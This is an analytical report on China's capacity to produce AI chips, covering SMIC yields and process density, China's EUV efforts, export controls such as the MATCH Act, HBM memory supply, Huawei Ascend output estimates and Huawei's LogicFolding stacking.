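### Yield and die size

The usual first estimate of yield assumes that defects fall on a wafer at random:

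Y = exp(−D × A)

Y is the share of dies without a defect, D is the number of defects per square millimetre, and A is the area of the die. Each process step adds defects, so the extra steps of multi-patterning raise D.

Epoch AI's example assumes a 70% yield for a 137 mm² phone die, which gives D = −ln(0.70) / 137 = 0.0026 defects per square millimetre, or about one defect per 384 mm². The table shows the formula's results for larger dies using this value, a pessimistic assumption and an optimistic one.

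| Die | Area (mm²) | If the phone die yields 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950, each of two dies | about 400 | 13% | 35% | 74% |
| Ascend 910C, each of two dies | about 665 | 3% | 18% | 60% |
| AI die near the maximum size | 800 | 2% | 12% | 54% |

A factory can have a respectable yield on phone chips and still be unable to make large AI dies economically. If the phone die's yield is 90%, the largest AI die's yield is 0.6 times that, but if the phone die's yield is 50%, the ratio falls to 0.035.

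Many of the dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, reportedly came from TSMC, while the Ascend 950 relies much more on SMIC. The table also shows that, in the 70% case, Huawei's move to smaller dies doubles the share of each wafer that ends up as working silicon. The factory can test dies before packaging, so it doesn't have to discard good dies along with bad ones. A design with a single 800 mm² die would yield only about a third as much working silicon per wafer, because 12% of such dies would work instead of 35%.

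TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes that N+3 is not a viable process for data-centre chips, because low yields on large dies would keep it from being a commercial success. The formula supports this for dies near the maximum size, but for the Ascend 950 the cost of wasted silicon looks bearable. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 177 dies of 400 mm², ignoring losses at the edge. If only 13% of them work, the wafer yields about 23 usable dies. If SMIC also charges about $18,700 per wafer, twice CSET's 2020 price for 7 nm, a pair of working dies would cost about $1,600, or 8% of the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the finished chip. Low yield matters mainly because it reduces the number of chips SMIC can make with its limited wafer capacity.

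Actual yields may be better than the formula implies. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies undamaged than if they were scattered randomly. AI chips also consist of many identical units, so Huawei can switch off a faulty one and sell the chip as a slower product. But yields could also be worse, because the formula counts only defects, and some dies without defects fail to reach the required speed or voltage.

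### Reported yields at SMIC

Published figures for SMIC's advanced processes range from 20% to 70%, and none has a named source inside the company.

The lowest yield estimate is for Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer. Tom's Hardware reported that only about one in five of its chips from SMIC met their targets. Unnamed industry insiders put the yield of advanced chips made with older lithography at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. A Korean news report reposted on the forum SemiWiki gave a 30% yield for SMIC's 5 nm-class process and a price 50% above TSMC's, but these were expectations from before production began. The highest estimate, 60% to 70%, came from an anonymous tipster on social media. Wccftech reported that another tipster's source said it was made up.

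These numbers conflict less than they seem to. The yields are hard to interpret because the reports leave out die area. With the defect density from Epoch AI's example, a 137 mm² die yields 70%, a 350 mm² die 40% and a 620 mm² die 20%, so the same production line could produce all three figures. The reports could equally all be wrong, or refer to different processes and years. They are too weak to establish SMIC's defect density, and the 35% yield for an Ascend 950 die is only an illustration.

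### Denser processes without EUV

SMIC can still make its transistors denser with DUV. STEEL Team and colleagues project two further processes, N+4 and N+5, from the dimensions they measured. For a given layout style, density rises as the product of gate spacing and row height falls. From N+3 to N+4, the product falls from 57 × 228 to 54 × 198, a factor of 1.22. The N+2 density in the table follows from the same rule.

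| Process | Gate spacing (nm) | Row height (nm) | Density (MTr/mm²) | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N+2 (2023) | 63 | 252 | about 93 | TSMC N7 |
| N+3 (2025) | 57 | 228 | 113.4 | TSMC N6 |
| N+4 (projected) | 54 | 198 | 137.8 | TSMC N5 |
| N+5 (projected) | 53 | 170 | 163.6 | Intel 18A, high-performance circuits |

For N+4, SMIC would remove one of the five fine wires that run through each row. The wire spacing in the layer that connects neighbouring circuits would have to shrink from 40 nm to about 35 nm, so that layer would also need quadruple patterning. The layer below would need it too, unless SMIC spaced those wires further apart and accepted less flexible routing. Each change is plausible alone, since Intel reached a similar gate spacing without EUV, but the difficulties add up. STEEL Team and colleagues expect N+4 to take longer than N+3, cost more and leave less margin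 for error.

N+5 would move power wires and some transistor contacts to the back of the wafer. That would free space on the front, so some of the fine wiring there could even be spaced further apart. But SMIC would have to thin the wafer, flip it and align new patterns with the transistors on the other side. N+5 could match the density of some leading-edge circuits, but only at far greater expense.

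David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, is more pessimistic. He told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink further with their current machines. The measured dimensions show no hard physical limit, so the disagreement is probably about whether another shrink is worth its cost. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make that shrink, probably in time for Huawei's Ascend 970, about three years after N+3. TSMC would still have roughly twice SMIC's transistor density throughout the decade. Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic, which adds transistors per package without a finer process.

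### China's EUV programme

China would no longer need most of this patterning if it had its own EUV machine. The machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin up to 50,000 times a second, turning them into a plasma that emits 13.5 nm light. Extremely precise mirrors then direct the light to the wafer.

Chinese engineers finished a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen in early 2025, according to people who spoke to Reuters. Jacobs summarises their account in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. The team includes former ASML employees and used parts from older machines bought second-hand. The prototype nearly fills a factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The government is targeting 2028 for working chips, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. The optics are a major obstacle. ASML's mirrors come from the German company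 Zeiss and take months to make, and the Chinese institute developing replacements still trails Zeiss in accuracy and consistency.

The programme had still not reached production in autumn 2026. In October, Huawei's consumer chief, Richard Yu, confirmed that China was developing an EUV machine but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Around the same time, a start-up called Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source with an output of over 15 watts but did not switch it on. Most of what is known about the device comes from the company, which expects to need another three to five years to commercialise it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*.

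ASML measures power after a mirror has gathered the light and focused it at the entrance to the rest of the machine. Langdao has not disclosed where it measured its 15 watts. A little over 2% of its laser's 1,000 watts becomes EUV light, so the plasma emits about 20 watts in all directions. The 15 watts were therefore probably measured at the plasma, and less would reach the rest of the machine. ASML's early systems had 11 watts at the wafer exposure stage in 2012, and it introduced sources of about 250 watts for commercial production in 2018 and 2019.

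A second start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million in November 2026, according to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). It uses solid-state lasers instead of the industry's carbon dioxide lasers, and mirrors assembled from many small elements. Its founder proposes using its prototype to inspect chips for defects and to develop light-sensitive coatings. This work helps build an EUV supply chain, but a light source is only one part of a lithography machine.

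ASML took six or seven years to get from an 11-watt EUV source to one fit for volume production. If China made its first working EUV chips between 2028 and 2030 and then took as long, volume production would begin between 2034 and 2037. China could be faster, because it is copying a proven design with the help of people who worked on the original. But the 2028 target is only for a prototype that can make working chips, and Epoch AI doubts that Chinese advanced lithography machines will be available before the end of the decade.

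### Controls on chipmaking machines

The Netherlands has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 it extended the controls to the best DUV machines. Chinese firms bought heavily from the models still available. Their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, then fell to 19% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

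A ban on new sales leaves those machines in place, so it mainly limits new factories. But the machines need spare parts, repairs and software updates, and ASML's technicians also help customers improve their performance. Without this support, stoppages would last longer and alignment would probably drift, which is especially harmful in multi-patterning because its margins are so small. Controls on servicing can therefore reduce the output of existing factories.

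Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, describes the Senate version of the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill that US senators from both parties introduced in April 2026. The US government would first have 150 days, extendable by up to 90, to persuade allies to adopt matching controls. If that failed and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain foreign equipment itself, including immersion DUV machines. Companies would also need US licences to service machines at designated Chinese factories, and the department would normally deny those licences.

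Congress has since softened the MATCH Act's servicing rule. Companies would still need US permission, but the bill no longer bans the work outright, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that in November the White House had given technical advice on the bill without endorsing it. In early December, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act. The bill is not yet law, but it is likely to pass because Congress has approved a defence act every year for half a century.

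The Dutch government opposes the bill even with the change. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill extremely unwise and unnecessary, and his cabinet wrote to Congress, according to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*. The government will consider how to resist the bill's application if it passes, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Trading Center's *ASML, l’Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*. Dutch cooperation matters because ASML has the machines, the parts and the trained staff.

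Opponents also argue that the bill would speed up China's own toolmaking. Aishengna, a state-backed company in Shanghai, has begun to make immersion DUV machines and plans about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Potkin (2026) reports that the machines need more testing and remain far from matching ASML's. All About Industries compares them to a model that ASML introduced in 2008. ASML makes 130 machines a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). The 25 machines Aishengna plans through 2027 would equal only about 7% of the 340 already installed. They could still be useful if they took over the coarser layers and freed ASML's machines for the fine ones.

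The first buyers are SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT, all of which the bill would cut off from ASML, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*. A refusal to service ASML's machines could also help Aishengna. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography specialist whom Hindustan Times cites, expects that Aishengna would then take over the machines, dismantle some to learn from them, and hire ASML's local staff.

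For AI chips, the effect of the MATCH Act would depend largely on how many servicing licences the United States grants. If it grants most of them, SMIC can keep its existing lines running and improve their yield, but will struggle to add new ones. If it refuses, output from the existing lines could fall before domestic machines are ready to replace them. A strict ban would also affect much more than AI, because China uses the same kind of equipment to make about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics.

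## How many AI chips China's factories can produce

To finish an Ascend, Huawei needs working logic dies, enough memory and a package that survives assembly. Whichever runs out first, dies or memory, sets the limit:

good dies = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield

finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (good dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

### A worked example for 2026

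If half of China's output at 7 nm and below went to the Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's 2026 chip that uses HBM, SMIC could make roughly 2.1 million of them a year. The lowest published estimate of that output is just under 20,000 wafers a month, so half would be about 120,000 wafers a year. Each wafer has room for about 177 dies of 400 mm². The research firm TrendForce puts the yield of SMIC's N+3 process at around 20% in *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025), which leaves about 35 good dies per wafer. SMIC would then make about 4.2 million good dies a year, and each chip uses two.

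*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output, or 1.5 million stacks. Each 950DT uses four stacks, so this would be enough for 375,000 chips. If 80% of the packages work, Huawei would finish 300,000 working chips.

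Memory is a much tighter limit than die production. SMIC could supply the dies for those chips from fewer than 1,800 wafers a month. Doubling its yield would not increase 950DT output, but another million memory stacks for Huawei would add 200,000 chips.

### How many wafers SMIC can process

Estimates of China's advanced logic capacity differ by more than a factor of two. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to reach 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. Sources who spoke to the Japanese newspaper Nikkei in February 2026 put the whole country below 20,000, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). One estimate may count installed capacity and the other actual output. The lower figure fits better with Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion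 in AI chip revenue* (2026), which gives a combined capacity of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 for all processes at 22 nm and below. If SMIC had 45,000 at 7 nm and below, at most 5,000 would remain for the older processes in that range.

Nikkei's sources also described a target of 100,000 wafers within one to two years and another 500,000 by 2030. Both are monthly figures, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tăng gấp 5 lần sản lượng chip tiên tiến*. The state would coordinate who gets the new capacity. Huawei would get the largest share, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and Moore Threads.

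SMIC has stockpiled foreign tools, and Huawei is adding two factories that could eventually exceed SMIC's comparable lines. But TrendForce saw little room for SMIC to expand, because export controls restrict its imports of key machines and spare parts, and switching to Chinese tools is making its production lines less stable. The 2030 target is at least 25 times the starting capacity that Nikkei's sources gave. That target is hard to treat as a forecast, because China's only maker of immersion lithography machines plans to build about 20 in 2027.

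New capacity also takes a long time to produce finished chips. JP Morgan analysts estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from the start of wafer processing to the finished package, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. At that pace, wafers that SMIC starts after April don't become finished chips until the following year.

### Are logic dies plentiful or scarce?

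Patel and colleagues argue that SMIC has more than enough capacity for Huawei's AI chips. They estimate that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could make over 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026, instead of about 300,000. Epoch AI's example defect rate implies an 18% yield for the 910C's large dies, or 19 good dies per wafer. Each chip needs two dies, so 5 million chips would take about 44,000 wafers a month. SMIC has that much capacity according to SemiAnalysis's figures but not Nikkei's, so it may be unable to make enough dies for 5 million chips, even though HBM supply is the tighter limit.

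*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's capacity as a more immediate constraint than design capability. It compares capacity with design, not memory, so this account and the one that treats memory as the bottleneck can both be right. According to TrendForce, Huawei, Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX, T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin all rely on SMIC's N+2 process. A small designer with low priority at SMIC can be short of wafers while Huawei has dies waiting for memory.

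Logic production also matters more for chips that don't use HBM. Huawei reportedly aims to make 750,000 units of the Ascend 950PR, which probably uses cheaper memory, and Epoch AI expects another 320,000 of the 950DT. At a 20% yield, these 1.07 million chips need about 6,300 wafers a month. That is a third of the capacity Nikkei's sources reported. Phone processors and more than a dozen other AI chip designers need the rest. On SemiAnalysis's figures, capacity would be ample for all of them.

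SMIC's results do not settle how many AI chips China's factories can produce. Tom's Hardware reported that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and Hua Hong 102.8%. But SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the surge came mostly from the parts around AI processors, such as power-management chips. In November, Zhao expected a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until mid-2028 or later. After that, AI memory might be roughly in balance while computing chips stay short, according to Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026). If Zhao is right, computing chips will replace memory as the tighter limit.

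Hua Hong's planned 7 nm line at Huali could ease the pressure on SMIC from 2027. Biren is already using the line for prototypes, according to The News International's *AI chip race*. At 3,000 wafers a month and a 20% yield, the line could supply dies for about 500,000 Ascend 950-sized chips a year. The 20% figure is a guess; Reuters could not find out Huali's yield or its main equipment suppliers, according to the Russian news site CNews.

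### China's own high-bandwidth memory

No Chinese company was making HBM in volume by November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). CXMT had hoped to start mass-producing HBM3 in the first half of the year, though Korean makers have already moved past that generation. In April, CXMT was still ordering only enough materials for samples, and an industry source in ZDNet Korea's *중 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'* said mass production in 2026 looked unlikely.

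By September, CXMT had begun risk production of the next generation, HBM3E, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* (2026). Risk production is an early run before a manufacturer has fully qualified its process. T-Head and Cambricon were testing the memory and could use it in products in 2027. In October, two people familiar with the work put CXMT's yield at 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. At those yields, CXMT needs two to three and a half times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same number of working parts. One of the two people said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests. CXMT still planned to start limited production by the end of the year because Chinese chip designers are so short of memory.

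CXMT has a commercial reason to go slowly on HBM. Its main business, ordinary memory, earned a gross margin of 85% in the first half of 2026, so each wafer it moves to low-yield HBM probably reduces its profit. Its share prospectus lists no HBM project. But CXMT is building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, worth at least $2.5 billion, and plans HBM lines at a new factory there that should reach volume production in 2027. XMC, a smaller chipmaker in Wuhan, has been building a line for 3,000 HBM wafers a month since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed any output.

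Forecasts of Chinese HBM output in 2026 depend heavily on assumptions about timing. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 only at the end of the year and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. These two assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's production using Chinese HBM by a factor of four, to 240,000 chips, which contain about 1 million HBM stacks. Without these assumptions, the estimate would be about 4 million stacks for Huawei alone. Patel and colleagues forecast 2 million. News since April suggests that even 1 million is too high for 2026.

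### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. It bases the Huawei total on the memory available to the company. The last column of the table is calculated from the chips' peak speeds, and the 910C's share is what remains of Epoch AI's total after subtracting the other chips.

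| Chip | Source of memory | Units | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from a stockpile and from smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | about 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

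Chips with foreign HBM make up a third of the units and more than two-fifths of the compute. Chips with HBM, whether foreign or domestic, provide only about 500,000 of the 880,000 H100e. The rest comes from the 950PR, which has less than half the 950DT's memory bandwidth. Huawei designed it for prefill, the stage in which a trained model processes a user's request before it starts to answer. Counting all 880,000 as training compute would therefore be generous.

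The source of the 950PR's memory is uncertain. Huawei calls the memory a proprietary HBM but does not name the manufacturer. Epoch AI infers that the memory is closer to LPDDR, which is used in phones, partly because, in a picture said to show the chip, the memory is too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

Epoch AI's estimate of the stockpile assumes that Huawei received 80% of the HBM that China bought before the controls took effect. It infers the amount of smuggled memory from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue, and calls this part highly speculative. But even at the extremes of its confidence intervals, Huawei's compute output is at most 6% of Nvidia's, and the central estimate is just under 4%. The total also agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025), citing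 Bloomberg, describes an older plan for at most 1.6 million dies, enough for only about 800,000 two-die chips.

The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are the least convincing part of the estimate, because CXMT was only preparing for limited production in October. Removing them would lower Huawei's total by 14%, to about 760,000 H100e, or 3.3% of Nvidia's output. This would barely change the comparison with Nvidia, but it would have a much larger effect on an estimate of what China can make without any foreign HBM.

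Huawei's expected revenue provides a rough check. In spring 2026, the company expected about $12 billion from AI processors that year, based on orders already received. At the start of the year, a 950PR card sold for roughly 60,000 yuan ($9,000) and a 910C board for about 90,000 yuan ($13,000), according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). At those prices, the quantities Epoch AI gives for these two chips would bring in a little over $12 billion, which would account for all of the expected revenue without any 950DT sales. Huawei therefore expected either to sell very few 950DTs in 2026 or to book most of the revenue from them in 2027.

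By September, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, because HBM prices had risen. The new price is almost twice the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed. At that price, Nvidia's B300 does about six times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT, compared with 3.4 times at $20,000.

Huawei acknowledged in September that it could not make enough chips for the domestic market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (2026). The AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a single site in Inner Mongolia, according to the Russian edition of *Inc.* That is half of Epoch AI's estimate for the chip's entire 2026 production.

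### Cambricon and the smaller designers

Cambricon, the internet company ByteDance's second-largest domestic supplier after Huawei, aimed to ship about 500,000 AI chips in 2026, including up to 300,000 of its two best models, the 590 and the newer 690. TrendForce doubted that SMIC could spare enough wafers, and Tom's Hardware cited memory as a second obstacle.

Cambricon's revenue of 6 billion yuan in the first half of the year suggests that it shipped less than half of its annual target. If it had shipped half, it would have earned only 24,000 yuan ($3,600) per chip, well below the 60,000 yuan that Huawei charged for a 950PR card. At Huawei's price, the same revenue would correspond to about 100,000 chips. Cambricon could still ship more in the second half, particularly if the 690 sells well.

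Reports disagree on whether the 690 is in mass production. In December 2025, TrendForce thought that large-scale production might slip to the second half of 2026. The broker Guohai Securities wrote in August that production had started early in the year, according to 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价* (2026). The broker describes a two-die chip with 196 GB of HBM3 that performs more than 700 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about 0.7 H100e. Even 300,000 of these chips would equal only about 210,000 H100e, a quarter of Epoch AI's figure for Huawei. Each would also need about twice as much HBM as the 96 GB version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship in 2026.

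Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller designer, doubled its planned 2026 deliveries to ByteDance to 100,000 chips, partly by giving up chips it had meant to use itself. Iluvatar and MetaX have raised their prices by about as much as Huawei and Cambricon have. These companies add to China's total, but they compete with Huawei for wafers and memory.

### Chinese memory alone, up to 2030

The stockpile of foreign HBM should run out in 2026, so Epoch AI also models how many chips Huawei could make with HBM from CXMT and XMC alone. It uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will devote 55,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. In its model, Huawei's share of CXMT's output falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other designers grow, while XMC produces a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

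Under these assumptions, Huawei's output rises from about 120,000 H100e in 2026 to around 1 million in 2028. Nvidia's reaches nearly 100 million, so Huawei's stays at around 1% of Nvidia's or less. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, Nvidia produces more than 20 times as much. Epoch AI assumes that memory remains the limit throughout, so Huawei's figures are upper bounds if SMIC or the packaging plants fall behind.

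Epoch AI's calculation for 2030 is much rougher. It assumes that by the end of that year, Chinese companies process 2 million DRAM wafers in total each month, well above another estimate of 1.4 million. It also assumes that they use 30% of these wafers for HBM, which is made of DRAM. This would be 18 times their HBM capacity at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, only 12% to 18% of Nvidia's estimated output for 2028. The result also depends on Epoch AI's guesses about the speed and memory of the Ascend 980, a chip due in 2029.

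Huawei has since brought its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. Scarce memory limits the benefit, because the 960DT is twice as fast as the 950DT but has 288 GB of memory, three times as much as the 96 GB version of the 950DT. A given supply of HBM would therefore provide a third less compute if used in 960DTs. A second version, the 960PR, will be twice as fast on 4-bit numbers as Huawei first announced. This mainly helps with running finished models, and it doesn't change the chip's value in H100e because its 8-bit speed is still the same as the 960DT's.

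### Why the process matters more as memory becomes available

Epoch AI divides the gap between Nvidia's output and Huawei's output with Chinese HBM into two factors: how much usable HBM each company has, and how much computing speed it pairs with each gigabyte.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total compute | about 200× | about 100× |
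| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

The third row is the product of the first two. On a logarithmic scale, the shortage of HBM accounts for about four-fifths of the compute gap in 2026 and just over half in 2028. If Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte stayed at 2.7×, the gap in 2028 would be about 30×, and Huawei would produce more than 3 million H100e instead of 1 million.

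Only part of the increase from 2.7× to 9× comes from Nvidia's better manufacturing process. Epoch AI's central assumption is that Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's main chip of 2028, will perform 38 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and have 256 GB of memory, which is about 150 trillion operations per second per gigabyte. The 96 GB version of the 950DT performs 21 trillion per gigabyte, and the 960DT only 14 trillion, because Huawei is adding memory faster than speed. Reports on Rubin Ultra's memory range from 192 GB to 1 TB, so the 9× is also uncertain.

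Huawei could narrow the gap by putting more logic beside each gigabyte of memory. SMIC probably has the capacity for this in 2026, because HBM would run out long before dies. It would be much harder by 2028. The Ascend 960 uses the same N+3 process as the 950, so doubling the 950's speed probably takes about twice the silicon, equivalent to four 400 mm² dies. Making 1 million of these chips would take roughly 7,000 wafers a month at a 35% yield, or 12,000 at 20%. To match Nvidia's compute per gigabyte, Huawei would need nine times as much logic, or about 60,000 to 106,000 wafers a month. Even SemiAnalysis's high estimate of SMIC's capacity in 2027 is only 80,000 wafers a month for all of its customers.

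With a process twice as dense, Huawei would need half as many wafers for the same compute, even before any gain in yield or clock speed. Using an older process matters little while Huawei has more dies than memory to pair with them, but once enough memory is available, the process directly limits how much compute each wafer provides.

Smuggling more memory would run into the same limit. In one of Epoch AI's scenarios, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers, for more than $40 billion. Huawei's output would then rise to about 11 million H100e, 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling on this scale implausible, and the chips would also need roughly 74,000 to 129,000 wafers a month.

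Even with unlimited memory, China would not match Nvidia's output by reaching its capacity target. If its factories reached 100,000 wafers a month, used all of them for the Ascend 950, and got 80% of packages to work, they would produce about 9 million H100e a year at a 20% die yield and 15 million at 35%. Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 is 23 million H100e.

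## Making up for weaker chips with stacking and larger clusters

A designer who cannot get denser transistors can still put more silicon in each package, stack silicon vertically, or link more chips together. Huawei is pursuing all three. Each makes its systems faster but uses more of the dies, memory and packaging capacity that China is short of.

### More silicon in each package

Huawei plans to make the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, four times as fast as the Ascend 950, using a process only about 20% denser. If clock speed and circuit design stayed the same, the 970 would need 4 / 1.2 = 3.3 times as much logic area, or about 2,700 mm² instead of 800 mm². That is more than three dies of the maximum size, or about seven of the 400 mm² dies used in the 950.

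Small dies improve yield on the wafer, but each extra piece in a package adds an assembly step that can fail. If 80% of Ascend 950DT packages work, as Epoch AI assumes, each of the six pieces (two logic dies and four memory stacks) is attached successfully about 96% of the time. At that rate, only 57% of packages with 15 pieces would work. The good dies and memory in a failed package are usually lost, so failures become more expensive as packages grow.

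Larger dies also have less memory bandwidth per arithmetic unit, because in current AI packages data enters and leaves a logic die through its edges. Doubling a die's width and height quadruples its area and the number of arithmetic units it can hold, but only doubles the length of its edges. Bonding memory directly on top of the logic would avoid this, because the connections could cover the whole surface.

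Nvidia is enlarging its packages too. TSMC plans to increase package size from 5.5 times the maximum die area in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. Bigger packages will improve Huawei's chips from one generation to the next, but they give it no advantage over Nvidia.

### How LogicFolding splits a circuit

In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack logic on logic, a method it calls LogicFolding. Tingbo He, who leads Huawei's chip business, describes the method in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026).

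In each clock cycle, a signal must travel from one storage element to the next through a chain of logic gates. The slowest of these chains, the critical path, limits the clock speed. Much of the delay comes from the wires between gates, and longer wires are slower because they have more resistance and capacitance. Designers add buffers along long wires to speed up the signal, but buffers use area and power.

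LogicFolding spreads the gates of a critical path across two dies bonded face to face. Some signals then travel a short distance vertically instead of crossing the die. These shorter paths need fewer buffers, so the chip can run faster or at a lower voltage.

The connections between the dies have to be extremely dense for this to work. HBM has traditionally joined its layers with tiny bumps of solder, which are too large for splitting a circuit across dies. Huawei uses hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads directly. Its pads are 1.5 micrometres apart, about twice the 0.72-micrometre spacing of the top wires on each die. The paper by He recommends keeping this ratio below three. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026), Huawei has made test chips with pads 1 micrometre apart and plans to match the wires' 0.72-micrometre spacing within three years.

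Every vertical connection adds resistance and capacitance, so folding a path helps only if it removes more delay than the connections add. Huawei folded only selected critical paths in its first chip.

### What the 2026 phone chip gained

That chip is the Kirin 9050 Pro, which went on sale in September 2026 in a folding phone. Huawei reports that transistor density rose from 155 to 238 million transistors per mm² and that the fastest core's clock speed rose from 2.75 to 3.1 GHz.

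Neither of Huawei's density figures is comparable with the 113 MTr/mm² that STEEL Team and colleagues measured for SMIC's N+3 process. Huawei calculates density by dividing two transistors by the product of gate spacing and row height. With N+3's dimensions of 57 and 228 nm, this gives 154 MTr/mm², almost exactly Huawei's starting figure of 155. The 155 and 113 figures therefore describe the same process under different formulas. For the folded chip, Huawei also counts the transistors in both layers but divides by the area of one.

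The chip therefore fits more transistors into its footprint but uses more silicon for each. The two dies measure just over 120 mm² each and together have about 70% more area than the previous chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*. Multiplying Huawei's densities by the footprints gives only about a third more transistors, so each one takes up nearly 30% more silicon than before. This is a disadvantage for a country short of advanced wafers.

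Part of the reason is that the two dies do different work. A teardown by the Chinese review channel Geekerwan and die photographs by the researcher Kurnal show that the lower die holds mostly cache and input/output circuits, while the upper die holds the arithmetic units. The lower die also loses about 8% of its usable area to roughly 80,000 vertical connections through its silicon. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝* reported that a social media analysis of the photographs identified the upper die as N+3 and the lower one as the older N+2.

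This layout is closer to AMD's V-Cache, which stacks a memory die on a processor, than to a processor folded in half. But Huawei's bonds are spaced 1.5 micrometres apart, compared with 9 micrometres in AMD's first version, which allows 36 times as many connections in the same area.

Huawei's power figures are harder to interpret because two papers by He use the same number for different claims. The May paper reported a 41% improvement in the efficiency of the fastest processor core. The September paper, according to TrendForce, reported a 41% reduction in power at the same performance. A 41% gain in efficiency would reduce power by only 29%, while a 41% reduction in power is a 69% gain in efficiency.

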